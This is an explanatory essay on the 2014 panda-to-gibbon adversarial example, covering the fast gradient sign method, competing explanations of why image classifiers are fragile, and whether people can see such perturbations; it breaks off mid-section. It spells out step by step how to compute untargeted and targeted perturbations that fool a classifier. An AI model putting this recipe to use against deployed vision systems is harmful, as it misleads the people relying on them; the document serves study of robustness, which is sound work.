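# The panda-to-gibbon image: how one figure came to stand for the fragility of neural networks

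## What does the picture show, and what was known before it?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a giant panda, which three Google researchers, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, published in December 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that an image classifier had labelled "panda" and altered it too slightly for most people to notice. The same classifier labelled the altered version "gibbon". The classifier was a neural network, a program that learns its task by adjusting a very large number of internal values until they fit a set of examples. The figure showing this result has since appeared in lectures, textbooks, survey articles and newspapers, and has become the usual illustration of how fragile neural networks can be.

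### The three panels

The figure is laid out as a sum. On the left is the original photograph, or clean image, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Next come a plus sign, the factor .007 and a square of coloured speckle that looks like television static, labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. After an equals sign, the panel on the right looks like the same panda but is labelled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

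The middle panel shows the speckle at full strength, but Goodfellow and colleagues multiplied every number in it by .007 before adding it to the photograph, so the speckle in the panda image on the right is more than a hundred times fainter than the one on display. Researchers call such a set of small changes a perturbation. This one looks like random noise, but they calculated it in a single step from the classifier's internal values to push the answer away from "panda". They did not aim for "gibbon" in particular, though that was the classifier's new answer.

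### From a photograph to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and a colour image normally holds three numbers for each pixel, the strengths of red, green and blue. Many image formats give each number 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. A classifier receives only these numbers and returns a label from a list its makers fixed in advance. Adding the speckle to the panda means adding one list of numbers to another, position by position.

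The classifier in the figure is GoogLeNet, which chooses among 1,000 labels. Its last step gives each label a percentage, and the percentages add up to 100. The figure shows the label with the highest percentage. "Confidence" here means that percentage, not how often the classifier is right. For the clean photograph, "panda" received 57.7 percent, and the remaining 42.3 percent was spread across the other 999 labels. For the altered photograph, "gibbon" received 99.3 percent.

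The odd label in the middle follows from the same arrangement. The list has no entry for "none of these", and the shares must add up to 100 percent, so GoogLeNet names some object or animal even for pure speckle. A nematode is a roundworm, and is one of the 1,000 labels. Its 8.2 percent share is well above the 0.1 percent that each label would get in an even split, but almost 92 percent still goes to other labels. The sum in the figure adds the images' pixel values, not their labels, so it doesn't add anything worm-like to the panda.

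### How good classifiers looked in 2014

The 1,000 labels come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people labelled by hand. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts its size at over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. Researchers mostly used a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, which was used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition, which began in 2010 and had drawn entrants from more than fifty institutions by 2014. All teams trained on the same images, and the organisers scored them on the same unseen test set. The usual score was the "top-5 error", the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses.

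That error fell quickly. The winner's error was 28.2 percent in 2010, 16.4 percent in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won, and 6.7 percent in 2014, when GoogLeNet won. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet as a network of 22 layers, each a stage of calculation that passes its results to the next. Its first author, Christian Szegedy, also co-wrote the panda paper, in which GoogLeNet, then the most recent winner, labels a panda a gibbon.

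People were only a little better on this test. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which appeared two months after the panda paper, cites an estimate by Russakovsky and colleagues of 5.1 percent for human error and reports a network that reached 4.94 percent. The human estimate came from a random subset of 1,500 test images, labelled by one person using a special interface that showed 13 example photographs beside each category name. Many of the human mistakes came from confusing near-identical categories or not knowing that a category was on the list. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* states that its result does not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Still, anyone who followed the field in late 2014 had good reason to think that classifiers were close to human level at naming what was in a photograph. A panda labelled "gibbon" looked very strange against that background,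 because no person would make that mistake with that picture.

### The ostriches of 2013

Specialists already knew about this kind of mistake. A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had shown in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could produce such errors at will, and had named the phenomenon. The paper has seven authors, from Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook, including Goodfellow, who was then at Montreal. They posted the first version on 21 December 2013 and the last in February 2014, and presented the paper that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

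Part of the paper concerns a different matter, whether single units deep inside a network stand for recognisable things. (The authors found that random mixtures of units served just as well.) The part that became famous begins with a search problem. Take an image *x* that the network *f* labels correctly, and choose some wrong label *l*. Then find the smallest perturbation *r* for which

*f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

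while every number in *x* + *r* stays within the range that a pixel may have. No formula gives the answer directly. Szegedy and colleagues looked for it with an optimisation routine called box-constrained L-BFGS, which starts from a first attempt and improves it over many rounds, with new calculations through the network in each. The "box" is the permitted range of pixel values. The routine found adversarial examples reliably, but it was slow.

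Their best-known figure shows the results for AlexNet in three columns: photographs that the network had labelled correctly, the perturbations at ten times their real strength, and the altered photographs. The altered photographs look the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich, Struthio camelus". They picked the photographs at random and discarded none afterwards. This makes the figure stronger evidence, since a hand-picked set might have shown only the few cases that worked.

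A comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shows that the damage came far more from the pattern of the changes than from their size. On a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, perturbations from the search with a typical size of 0.063 reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 0.1, more than one and a half times as large, left it at 51 percent.

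Szegedy and colleagues also found that many adversarial examples made for one network fooled others, including networks with a different design and networks trained on a different portion of the training images. These networks misclassified far more of the adversarial examples than of images altered with stronger random noise. This tendency, now called transfer, was harder to explain than their other finding. If each network had its own quirks, an image built around one network's quirks should not have fooled another.

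### What nobody could explain

By the autumn of 2014, researchers had established the facts fairly well but not the reasons for them. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* is a useful record of what was known then. Shalizi, a statistician, led a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University through the 2013 paper on 13 November 2014, about a month before the panda paper appeared. In 2019 he put his slides online with notes on the discussion.

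As he described the difficulty, the networks did well on new images, yet very close to an image they labelled correctly was another that looked identical and that they got wrong. They were not overfitting in any obvious sense, because a model that overfits has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones.

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples might be spread among images the way rational numbers are spread along the number line. A number picked at random is almost certain not to be a fraction, yet there are fractions as close as one likes to any point. Adversarial examples might likewise be so rare that a test set would practically never contain one, yet so finely scattered that nearly every image had one close by. They also studied the network's stability by calculating upper limits on how far each layer could magnify a change in its input.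 Shalizi was not persuaded, because the calculation gave only an upper limit and described the network as a whole, while the puzzle was about what happens near a particular image. His objection seems right. A high limit on magnification allows for adversarial examples but doesn't show that any exist, and it doesn't explain why two separate networks should fail on the same picture.

Shalizi wondered whether the networks were doing exactly what their designers had trained them to do. Even ten million training images leave wide gaps around each image, and nothing in the training rewards steady behaviour inside those gaps. He also wanted someone to try the same search on a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to see whether the fault was specific to neural networks. David Choi, another member of the group, suggested that the fault might be a general feature of spaces with very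 many dimensions, where most points lie close to a boundary between labels. Choi's suggestion is the closest in the notes to the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues were about to publish, though their argument is different.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) appeared in the same month as the panda figure. Szegedy and colleagues had changed images in ways that a person could not see but that altered the network's label. Nguyen and colleagues instead produced what they called "fooling images", which no person would recognise as anything but which leading networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99 percent confidence. Some were close to pure static. The speckle in the panda figure is similar, but GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with only 8.2 percent confidence.

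### What the new paper claimed to add

Those who had speculated about the cause mostly blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, meaning that their output can change in very complicated ways between one training example and the next. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. When an input has many numbers, tiny changes that all push the sum in the same direction add up to a large one. If they were right, much simpler models should have the same weakness, and the 2013 paper had already found it in one of them. They also offered an explanation for transfer, which is that models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that misleads one will often mislead another.

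Goodfellow and colleagues used this explanation to derive the fast gradient sign method, which replaces the long search of 2013 with a single step. Szegedy and colleagues had seen some benefit from mixing adversarial examples into a network's training, but their search was too slow to run repeatedly while a network was learning. The new method was fast enough to make new adversarial examples throughout training, a procedure now known as adversarial training. On MNIST, it lowered one network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent, or ten fewer mistakes in a test set of 10,000. It reduced errors on adversarial examples much more. A network of this kind got 89.4 percent of them wrong without the procedure, while a larger version trained with it got 17.9 percent wrong. The larger network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4 percent.

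"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" does not present the problem as solved. It compares the classifiers of the day to a "Potemkin village", convincing on naturally occurring images but exposed as a front by images that do not occur naturally. Other researchers had begun to design networks that would resist such inputs, but according to the paper, none had yet succeeded without losing accuracy on clean images.

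Goodfellow and colleagues presented the work at the next ICLR, held in San Diego from 7 to 9 May 2015. Submissions were due on 19 December 2014 and decisions on 20 March 2015 (ICLR, 2015). The paper was accepted for the main conference as a poster and shown on board 20 on the last morning. The twenty-minute talks went to other work, including the paper on VGG, the network that had finished just behind GoogLeNet in the ImageNet competition. The body of the paper refers to the panda figure in only one short sentence, as a demonstration that the fast method also works on ImageNet.

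## How was the panda turned into a gibbon, and why did it work?

The panda figure demonstrates the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The method takes the photograph, its correct label, the classifier's internal values and a limit on how much any single number in the image may change. It produces the altered image with one pass forwards through the network and one backwards.

### The recipe

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the perturbation, written *η*, as

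*η* = *ε* sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

Here *x* is the photograph as a list of numbers, *y* is its correct label, "panda", and *θ* stands for all the network's internal values. *J* is the cost, a measure of error that rises as the correct label's share falls. The gradient, ∇ₓ*J*, has one entry for each number in the photograph, showing how fast the cost would rise, or fall if the entry is negative, if that number went up slightly. The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Epsilon, *ε*, is the most that any number in the photograph may change.

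For the panda, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Run the photograph through GoogLeNet and compute the cost for "panda". In classifiers of this kind the cost is normally the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's share, so a share of 57.7 percent gives a cost of about 0.55.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient. Engineers use the same procedure, backpropagation, to train networks, but there they adjust the internal values and leave the images alone. Here the internal values stay fixed and the image changes.
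3. Keep only the signs. The resulting pattern of pluses and minuses is the coloured speckle in the middle panel.
4. Multiply the pattern by epsilon, which is .007 in the figure.
5. Add the result to the photograph.

The network gives the altered image a 99.3 percent probability of being a "gibbon", which leaves at most about 0.7 percent for "panda". The loss for "panda" therefore rises from 0.55 to about 5 or more.

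Step 3 discards the sizes of the gradient's entries because FGSM measures a perturbation by the max norm, which counts only the largest single change. Once one number has moved by .007, all the others can move by .007 without making the perturbation any larger. The most damaging choice is therefore to move every number the full distance in whichever direction raises the error, including numbers that hardly matter on their own. If the limit applied to the overall length of the perturbation instead, the best step would follow the gradient itself, with larger moves where the influence is larger. Both calculations treat the error as if it rose in a straight line over the whole step, which is only an approximation for a deep network.

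Nobody chose the label "gibbon", because the formula includes only the label "panda". The step moves the image in the direction that lowers the probability of "panda" fastest. Other labels gain the probability that "panda" loses, and in this case nearly all of it went to "gibbon". Goodfellow and colleagues do not explain why it went to "gibbon" rather than, for example, another ape or a bear.

An attacker who wants a particular answer can compute the step with the desired label in place of "panda", then subtract it from the image instead of adding it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that force a chosen label with attacks that accept any wrong label, using pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images. Forcing a chosen label took a larger perturbation, though the difference shrank as image size increased.

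### Many small changes, one large sum

To explain why so faint a change can have so large an effect, Goodfellow and colleagues began with something much simpler than GoogLeNet, a single weighted sum. Such a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as *w*·*x*. An image that stores each number in 8 bits holds no information about differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer to two images that differ by less than this everywhere. A weighted sum with many inputs may not. If someone adds a perturbation *η* to the image, the sum becomes

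*w*·(*x* + *η*) = *w*·*x* + *w*·*η*.

The last term is the whole effect of the perturbation. It is largest when every change has the same sign as its weight, so that *η* = *ε* sign(*w*) and each change raises the sum. (The paper prints sign(*w*) alone at this point, but its result requires the *ε*.) With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the sum rises by *ε* × *m* × *n*. The total effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

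Classifiers for ImageNet commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose that epsilon is .007, as in the figure, and that the weights average .005 in size. The value .005 is only an illustration and does not come from GoogLeNet. One input then moves the sum by an average of .000035, which is negligible. If all the inputs push the same way, the sum moves by

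.007 × .005 × 150,528 ≈ 5.3.

If a coin toss instead decides the sign of each change, about half the changes push the sum up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical net movement grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and that square root is about 388. If the weights are all of similar size, the movement comes to .000035 × 388, or roughly .014. Both perturbations change every input by exactly .007, but the aligned one moves the sum almost 400 times as far. The 2013 experiment on handwritten digits had shown the same contrast.

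A change of 5.3 is large for a classifier. If one label's score rises by 5.3 relative to another's, the final step multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 200.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A weighted sum responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when something else in the image is far stronger. The speckle lines up with the weights better than the panda's shape does, even though the shape is much easier for a person to see.

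### From one sum to a deep network

GoogLeNet has many layers of weighted sums, with simple nonlinear operations in between. Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that these operations bend the network's response too little to matter when the image changes so slightly. Designers deliberately choose nearly linear components because they make a network easier to train. One common component, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a network built from such parts behaves almost like a weighted sum near a given image, a single step calculated on that assumption should be enough to fool it.

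The panda shows that a method that needs little computation can fool a network, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) presents this success as evidence that networks are too linear. Other people who reproduce the figure usually leave out this claim and use the panda to illustrate fragility in general. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, introduces adversarial examples with a picture of a panda. It cites the 2014 paper among works on attack methods, not among attempts to explain the phenomenon.

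One photograph could not carry much of the argument anyway. The error rates in the paper are better evidence:

| Model | Images | Epsilon | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | .25 | 99% |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | .25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | .25 | 89.4% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | MNIST | .25 | 91.1% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | .25 | 55.4% |
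| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | .1 | 87.15% |

A shallow softmax classifier computes one weighted sum for each label, with no intermediate layers. A maxout network has intermediate layers, and each of its units outputs the largest of several weighted sums. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The paper gives no comparable rate for ImageNet.

These perturbations are much stronger than the one added to the panda. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an epsilon of .25 is a quarter of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

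Logistic regression is the clearest case because FGSM is exact for it. The model chooses between two labels using one weighted sum, so the gradient lies along the same line for every image, and FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that the max norm allows. With 784 pixels and an epsilon of .25, that perturbation moves the sum by 196 times the average absolute weight. The attack raised the model's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6 to 99 percent.

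Goodfellow and colleagues also tested how the length of the step affects a deep network. They moved an image of one digit different distances along the FGSM direction and recorded a maxout network's scores for all ten labels. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers held over a wide range of epsilon. This is good evidence against the 2013 proposal by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, scattered like fractions on the number line, because a slightly different step should often miss such pockets.

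The RBF network in the table is much less linear than the other models because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It still got more than half the adversarial examples wrong, but with almost no confidence. It was also a poor classifier in general. When the team built similar but deeper models, those that resisted the perturbations could not fit even their training data.

A comparison of the models' wrong answers partly supported the paper's explanation of transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3 percent, still far above the roughly 11 percent expected from random guessing among nine wrong digits.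 The RBF network also gave the same label as the softmax classifier 53.6 percent of the time, which the team took as evidence that it too behaves partly like a linear model. They acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every error that transferred.

### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described the linear explanation as generally accepted and then argued against it. They pointed out that the shift *ε* × *m* × *n* grows with the number of inputs, but so does the ordinary sum *w*·*x*, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. In the worked example above, twice as many inputs would double the shift from 5.3 to about 10.5, but would also double the sum it has to overcome. To check this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200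 by 200 pixels, more than fifty times as many inputs. A linear classifier was no more fragile on the large digits, since the perturbations needed to fool it on 99 percent of them looked just as strong as before.

Enlarging a digit adds no new detail, however, and the result is different for real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. They then measured the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90 percent of the images. For the most robust network at each size, this change was about 6 times smaller for the largest food pictures than for the smallest, and more than 20 times smaller for the AI-generated images. The typical change to a pixel therefore fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.5. The largest images had 39 times as many inputs as the smallest, so the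 linear formula, with the same average weight and the same shift required, would predict a 39-fold fall. More inputs do seem to make a network easier to fool, but by much less than the formula predicts.

Tanay and Griffin's second objection was that a linear model need not have adversarial examples. They made up two classes of image, both with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs learned to ignore the noise and use the whole of the right half. The only way to move an image from one class to the other was to turn the right half from black through grey to white, and a person would then agree with the new label.

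Tanay and Griffin also doubted whether the logistic regression result was the same phenomenon as the panda. The perturbation that fools a linear model on 3s and 7s is plainly visible, and to them it looked like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted from it, though Goodfellow and colleagues had found it hard to connect with the two digits. The perturbation that fools GoogLeNet is a faint, fine-grained speckle that resembles nothing. If Tanay and Griffin are right, we can learn little about the panda from the linear model, where the mathematics is exact.

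They proposed that small changes can fool a classifier because of the angle of the boundary between two labels. Real photographs occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on that sheet and still tilt so far that it runs close to the photographs, just off the sheet. It then takes only a small change to cross the boundary, in a direction in which real photographs hardly vary. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports a direct demonstration in which researchers tilted a linear classifier of 3s and 7s. The classifier performed equally well on ordinary digits but became easier to fool the further they tilted it.

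Despite these objections, the arithmetic of the weighted sum correctly gives the effect of a perturbation on a model with given weights, but it does not explain why training produces weights that respond to meaningless speckle when better ones may exist.

Other evidence suggests that networks are less linear than the explanation requires. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out that attacks work better than FGSM when they take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. On a perfectly straight slope, the gradient would be the same everywhere, so recalculating it would not help. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, lists experimental support for the linear hypothesis alongside Tanay and Griffin's criticism of it. The survey also describes results in which classifiers with flatter boundaries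 were more robust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too little curvature is the problem.

The best later support for the linear view comes from untrained networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step is enough to fool small networks with random weights. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a related result that also covers networks with more layers. According to the 2022 paper, geometry can explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why a method as simple as FGSM finds them so easily. Adversarial examples can therefore arise without training data or a training procedure, though these may still be the main cause in trained networks.

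### Patterns that are useful but fragile

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the cause lies in the photographs. They define a feature as any pattern in the data that helps to predict the label. People rely on features such as ears and fur, which survive small changes to the pixels. Photographs also contain faint patterns that can be good predictors but that people do not notice and a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features. A network can learn to use them because training rewards correct predictions, whichever patterns they are based on. On this account, the speckle may have weakened faint patterns associated with pandas and strengthened others associated with gibbons in ImageNet.

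In their best-known experiment, they perturbed images towards a wrong label and then gave them that label in a new training set. To a person, this set is full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so the perturbations must have carried information about the labels that also holds for real photographs. The linear argument gives no reason to expect this. The result also suggests a simple explanation of transfer, which is that two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same faint patterns. In a companion experiment, the team built a training set from robust features only, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance to attack.

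Researchers have since disagreed about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things that people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than meaningless quirks of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features at all. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", do not use such features and come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. The experiment with the wrong labels shows that some perturbations carry useful patterns, but it does not show that the panda's speckle did.

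### Labels that claim almost every image

Geometric explanations are based on the regions of image space that belong to each label. Several mathematicians have proved that in a space with enough dimensions nearly every point lies close to a boundary between regions, which makes adversarial examples unavoidable. The proofs assume that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption and found that the images in real classes are packed into extremely small volumes, and more tightly as the images get larger. With realistic values, the theorem they examined gives no useful prediction. Their networks still became easier to fool as the images grew. They leave open whether this is due to the combination of geometry and data or to the design of the networks.

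To measure the regions, Salvatore and colleagues started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until the network assigned it a given label with high confidence. They repeated this many times for each label and calculated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. In a standard ImageNet network, the images for one label varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in about 20.

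A region with so many dimensions fills almost the whole space, so it passes close to any image. If GoogLeNet's regions are similar, there was a "gibbon" image very near the panda, and probably one for each of the other labels too. Goodfellow and colleagues came close to this idea in 2014, when they wrote that networks classify correctly only in a thin layer around real data.

Across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool. Even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 for real photographs. The pattern is clear, but it does not prove that large regions cause the weakness, because training a network to resist attack might shrink the regions as a side effect. The account also does not explain why ordinary training assigns so much of the space to one label.

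### Features that share directions

Another proposed explanation is that networks store more features than they can keep fully separate. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent thousands of features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. When one feature is active, those that overlap with it appear slightly active too. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so this interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, choosing each so that its interference pushes the same unrelated feature upwards. These small effects add up as they do in the linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

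Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Changing the data so that the networks used more superposition generally made them easier to fool. Training the networks to resist attack reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they could test only the second effect and had to estimate superposition indirectly.

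They also counted how many features were active in ResNet18 on clean and on altered images. A multi-step attack raised the number 2.8-fold in the network's last main stage. FGSM, the one-step method behind the panda, raised it by less than 2 percent there and by about 28 percent in the first layer. This part of their evidence is therefore much weaker for FGSM than for stronger attacks.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted which perturbation should do the most damage in a small network where they knew how the features overlapped. An attack program found perturbations very close to the predicted one. When the network had enough room to give every class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The paper also offers a more detailed explanation of transfer. Networks whose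 features overlapped in the same way shared 98 percent of their adversarial examples, while networks with unrelated arrangements shared only 5 percent.

Stevinson and colleagues' tests on image classifiers may also help to explain why an attack produces a particular label that nobody chose. One attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as predicted from the overlaps in the network's last layer. Similar overlaps could have helped to determine which label gained when the panda's score fell. The effect depended heavily on the number of dimensions in that layer. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions for ten classes, but 0.16 with ten dimensions, although attacks still succeeded. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.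 They present their work as a refinement of the linear explanation, in which near-linearity lets an attacker use the gradient and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive.

There is still no agreed explanation. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, found none that was universally accepted, and Salvatore and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists local linearity as a possible cause, along with non-robust features and the geometry of decision boundaries. Several of these causes could operate together, and the evidence doesn't yet show how much each contributes. The 2025 and 2026 studies described here used networks other than GoogLeNet, so they don't establish which causes applied to the panda photograph.

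## Is the difference between the two pandas really invisible?

In the caption of the panda figure, Goodfellow and colleagues call the perturbation "imperceptibly small". They support this with a remark about how computers store images, not with a test on people. Later tests suggest people miss changes of about this size. It is less clear whether the published picture on the right contains the change.

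### The magnified speckle

The speckle in the middle panel is magnified about 143 times. It looks garish, probably because it consists only of plus and minus signs. If the panel draws +1 as full brightness and −1 as none, almost every pixel is black, white or one of six saturated colours. At its true strength on a grey background, the speckle would look like plain grey.

The only sign of the magnification is the easily overlooked factor .007 in front of the panel. A reader who misses it may think the network failed because someone laid heavy static over the panda. Szegedy and colleagues were more explicit in their 2013 caption, which lecture slides from Bar-Ilan University (2021) reproduce. They stated the tenfold magnification in words and explained that they had shifted the values by 128, so that mid-grey means no change.

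### Would the change survive in an 8-bit file?

Three texts that Goodfellow wrote or co-wrote describe the size of the perturbation in ways that are hard to reconcile. According to the caption in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, .007 matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, which is one level out of 256. In 2015, Goodfellow wrote in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change applies to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit image used for publication. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) states that the perturbation is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it.

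An 8-bit file stores colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a change of one full level would alter it. Software converts these values to the range that GoogLeNet takes as input, and whether .007 amounts to a full level depends on that range. The table shows what happens to a colour value stored as 100 if someone adds or subtracts .007 after the conversion and then saves the result in 8 bits.

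| Input range | One level | .007 in levels | New value | Rounded to the nearest level | Fraction dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | .0039 | 1.8 | 101.8 or 98.2 | 102 or 98 | 101 or 98 |
| −1 to 1 | .0078 | 0.9 | 100.9 or 99.1 | 101 or 99 | 100 or 99 |

The caption fits a range of −1 to 1, where .007 is about nine tenths of a level. Neill Patterson, a student at the University of Toronto, read it the same way in his slides, *Adversarial Examples* (not the 2018 survey of that name). He explained epsilon as just under 1/2⁷, or .0078, although he misplaced the decimal point and wrote 0.07. His slides are one reader's interpretation, not independent evidence about GoogLeNet. The team may also have cut a true epsilon of .0078 to three decimal places, in which case the change was exactly one level.

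On this reading, Elsayed and colleagues were right that the perturbation is smaller than one level, but an 8-bit file would not necessarily lose it. Rounding to the nearest level would turn each change into a full level, except where that would push a value below 0 or above 255. Dropping the fraction would cancel the upward changes and enlarge the downward ones to a full level. If the team had shrunk the photograph first, many of its values would have started between two levels, and rounding would still have moved about nine in ten of them to a different level.

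Ordinary rounding would restore the clean image completely only if .007 were less than half a level. GoogLeNet's inputs would then have to span more than about 3.6, not 2, and the caption would be wrong. Goodfellow's 2015 statement is therefore hard to derive from the published number, though he may have known something about how the team exported the image. Anyone with the original files could check this by subtracting one panda image from the other.

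If Goodfellow's statement is literally true, the two published pandas are the same picture, and GoogLeNet would label both of them "panda". The label "gibbon" would belong to a list of 32-bit numbers that the figure cannot show. If the panda on the right does contain the rounded changes, its colours differ from the original's by one level in 256, and resizing or compression before publication may have changed them further. Either way, the two panels look alike, and readers cannot tell by eye whether the one on the right is the image that fooled GoogLeNet.

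### How large a change do people notice?

The closest test to the panda's case is in Redgrave and Czajka (2025), *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online and showed each one 50 pictures of birds, made from ten photographs. Each photograph appeared once clean and four times perturbed, at an epsilon of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. The participants first saw examples of clean, barely altered and heavily altered images, then judged the pictures one at a time as altered or not.

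Participants in the study almost always missed the smallest changes. They identified most of the images with changes of 4 levels or more, and over 80 percent of those with changes of 8. The panda's perturbation, at about 0.9 of a level, is slightly below the weakest one in the study. However, participants did not have the clean photograph beside the altered one, and someone switching between the two might notice more.

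Networks fail well before people start to notice anything. Redgrave and Czajka attacked two ordinarily trained networks on the same collection of bird photographs, using a set of four attack programs that is much more thorough than FGSM. An epsilon of 1 level reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 73.7 to 0.15 percent and DenseNet121's from 76.9 to 0.05 percent. So the usual lesson of the panda figure is correct in that a change people hardly ever notice can destroy a network's accuracy, even if the figure itself cannot demonstrate this.

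An early study conflated noticing a change with being misled by it. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) altered some of the pixels in handwritten digits and asked 349 people online about the results. Nearly all the digits remained recognisable. Zhou and Firestone (2019) report in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that Papernot and colleagues concluded that people could not perceive the changes. But the changes affected as many as 14 percent of the pixels and often covered important parts of the digit, so people could presumably see them clearly and still read the digit.

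### Can the same kind of change mislead people?

In his 2015 article, Goodfellow listed common myths about adversarial examples, including the claim that nobody knew whether the human brain makes similar mistakes. He argued that if it did, the images would transfer from models to people and work as optical illusions, which they plainly do not.

Elsayed and colleagues, including Goodfellow, tested this in 2018. They reasoned that a perturbation that transfers very well between networks might also transfer to people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input images to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. Epsilon was 32 levels, about 36 times the panda's and large enough for people to notice.

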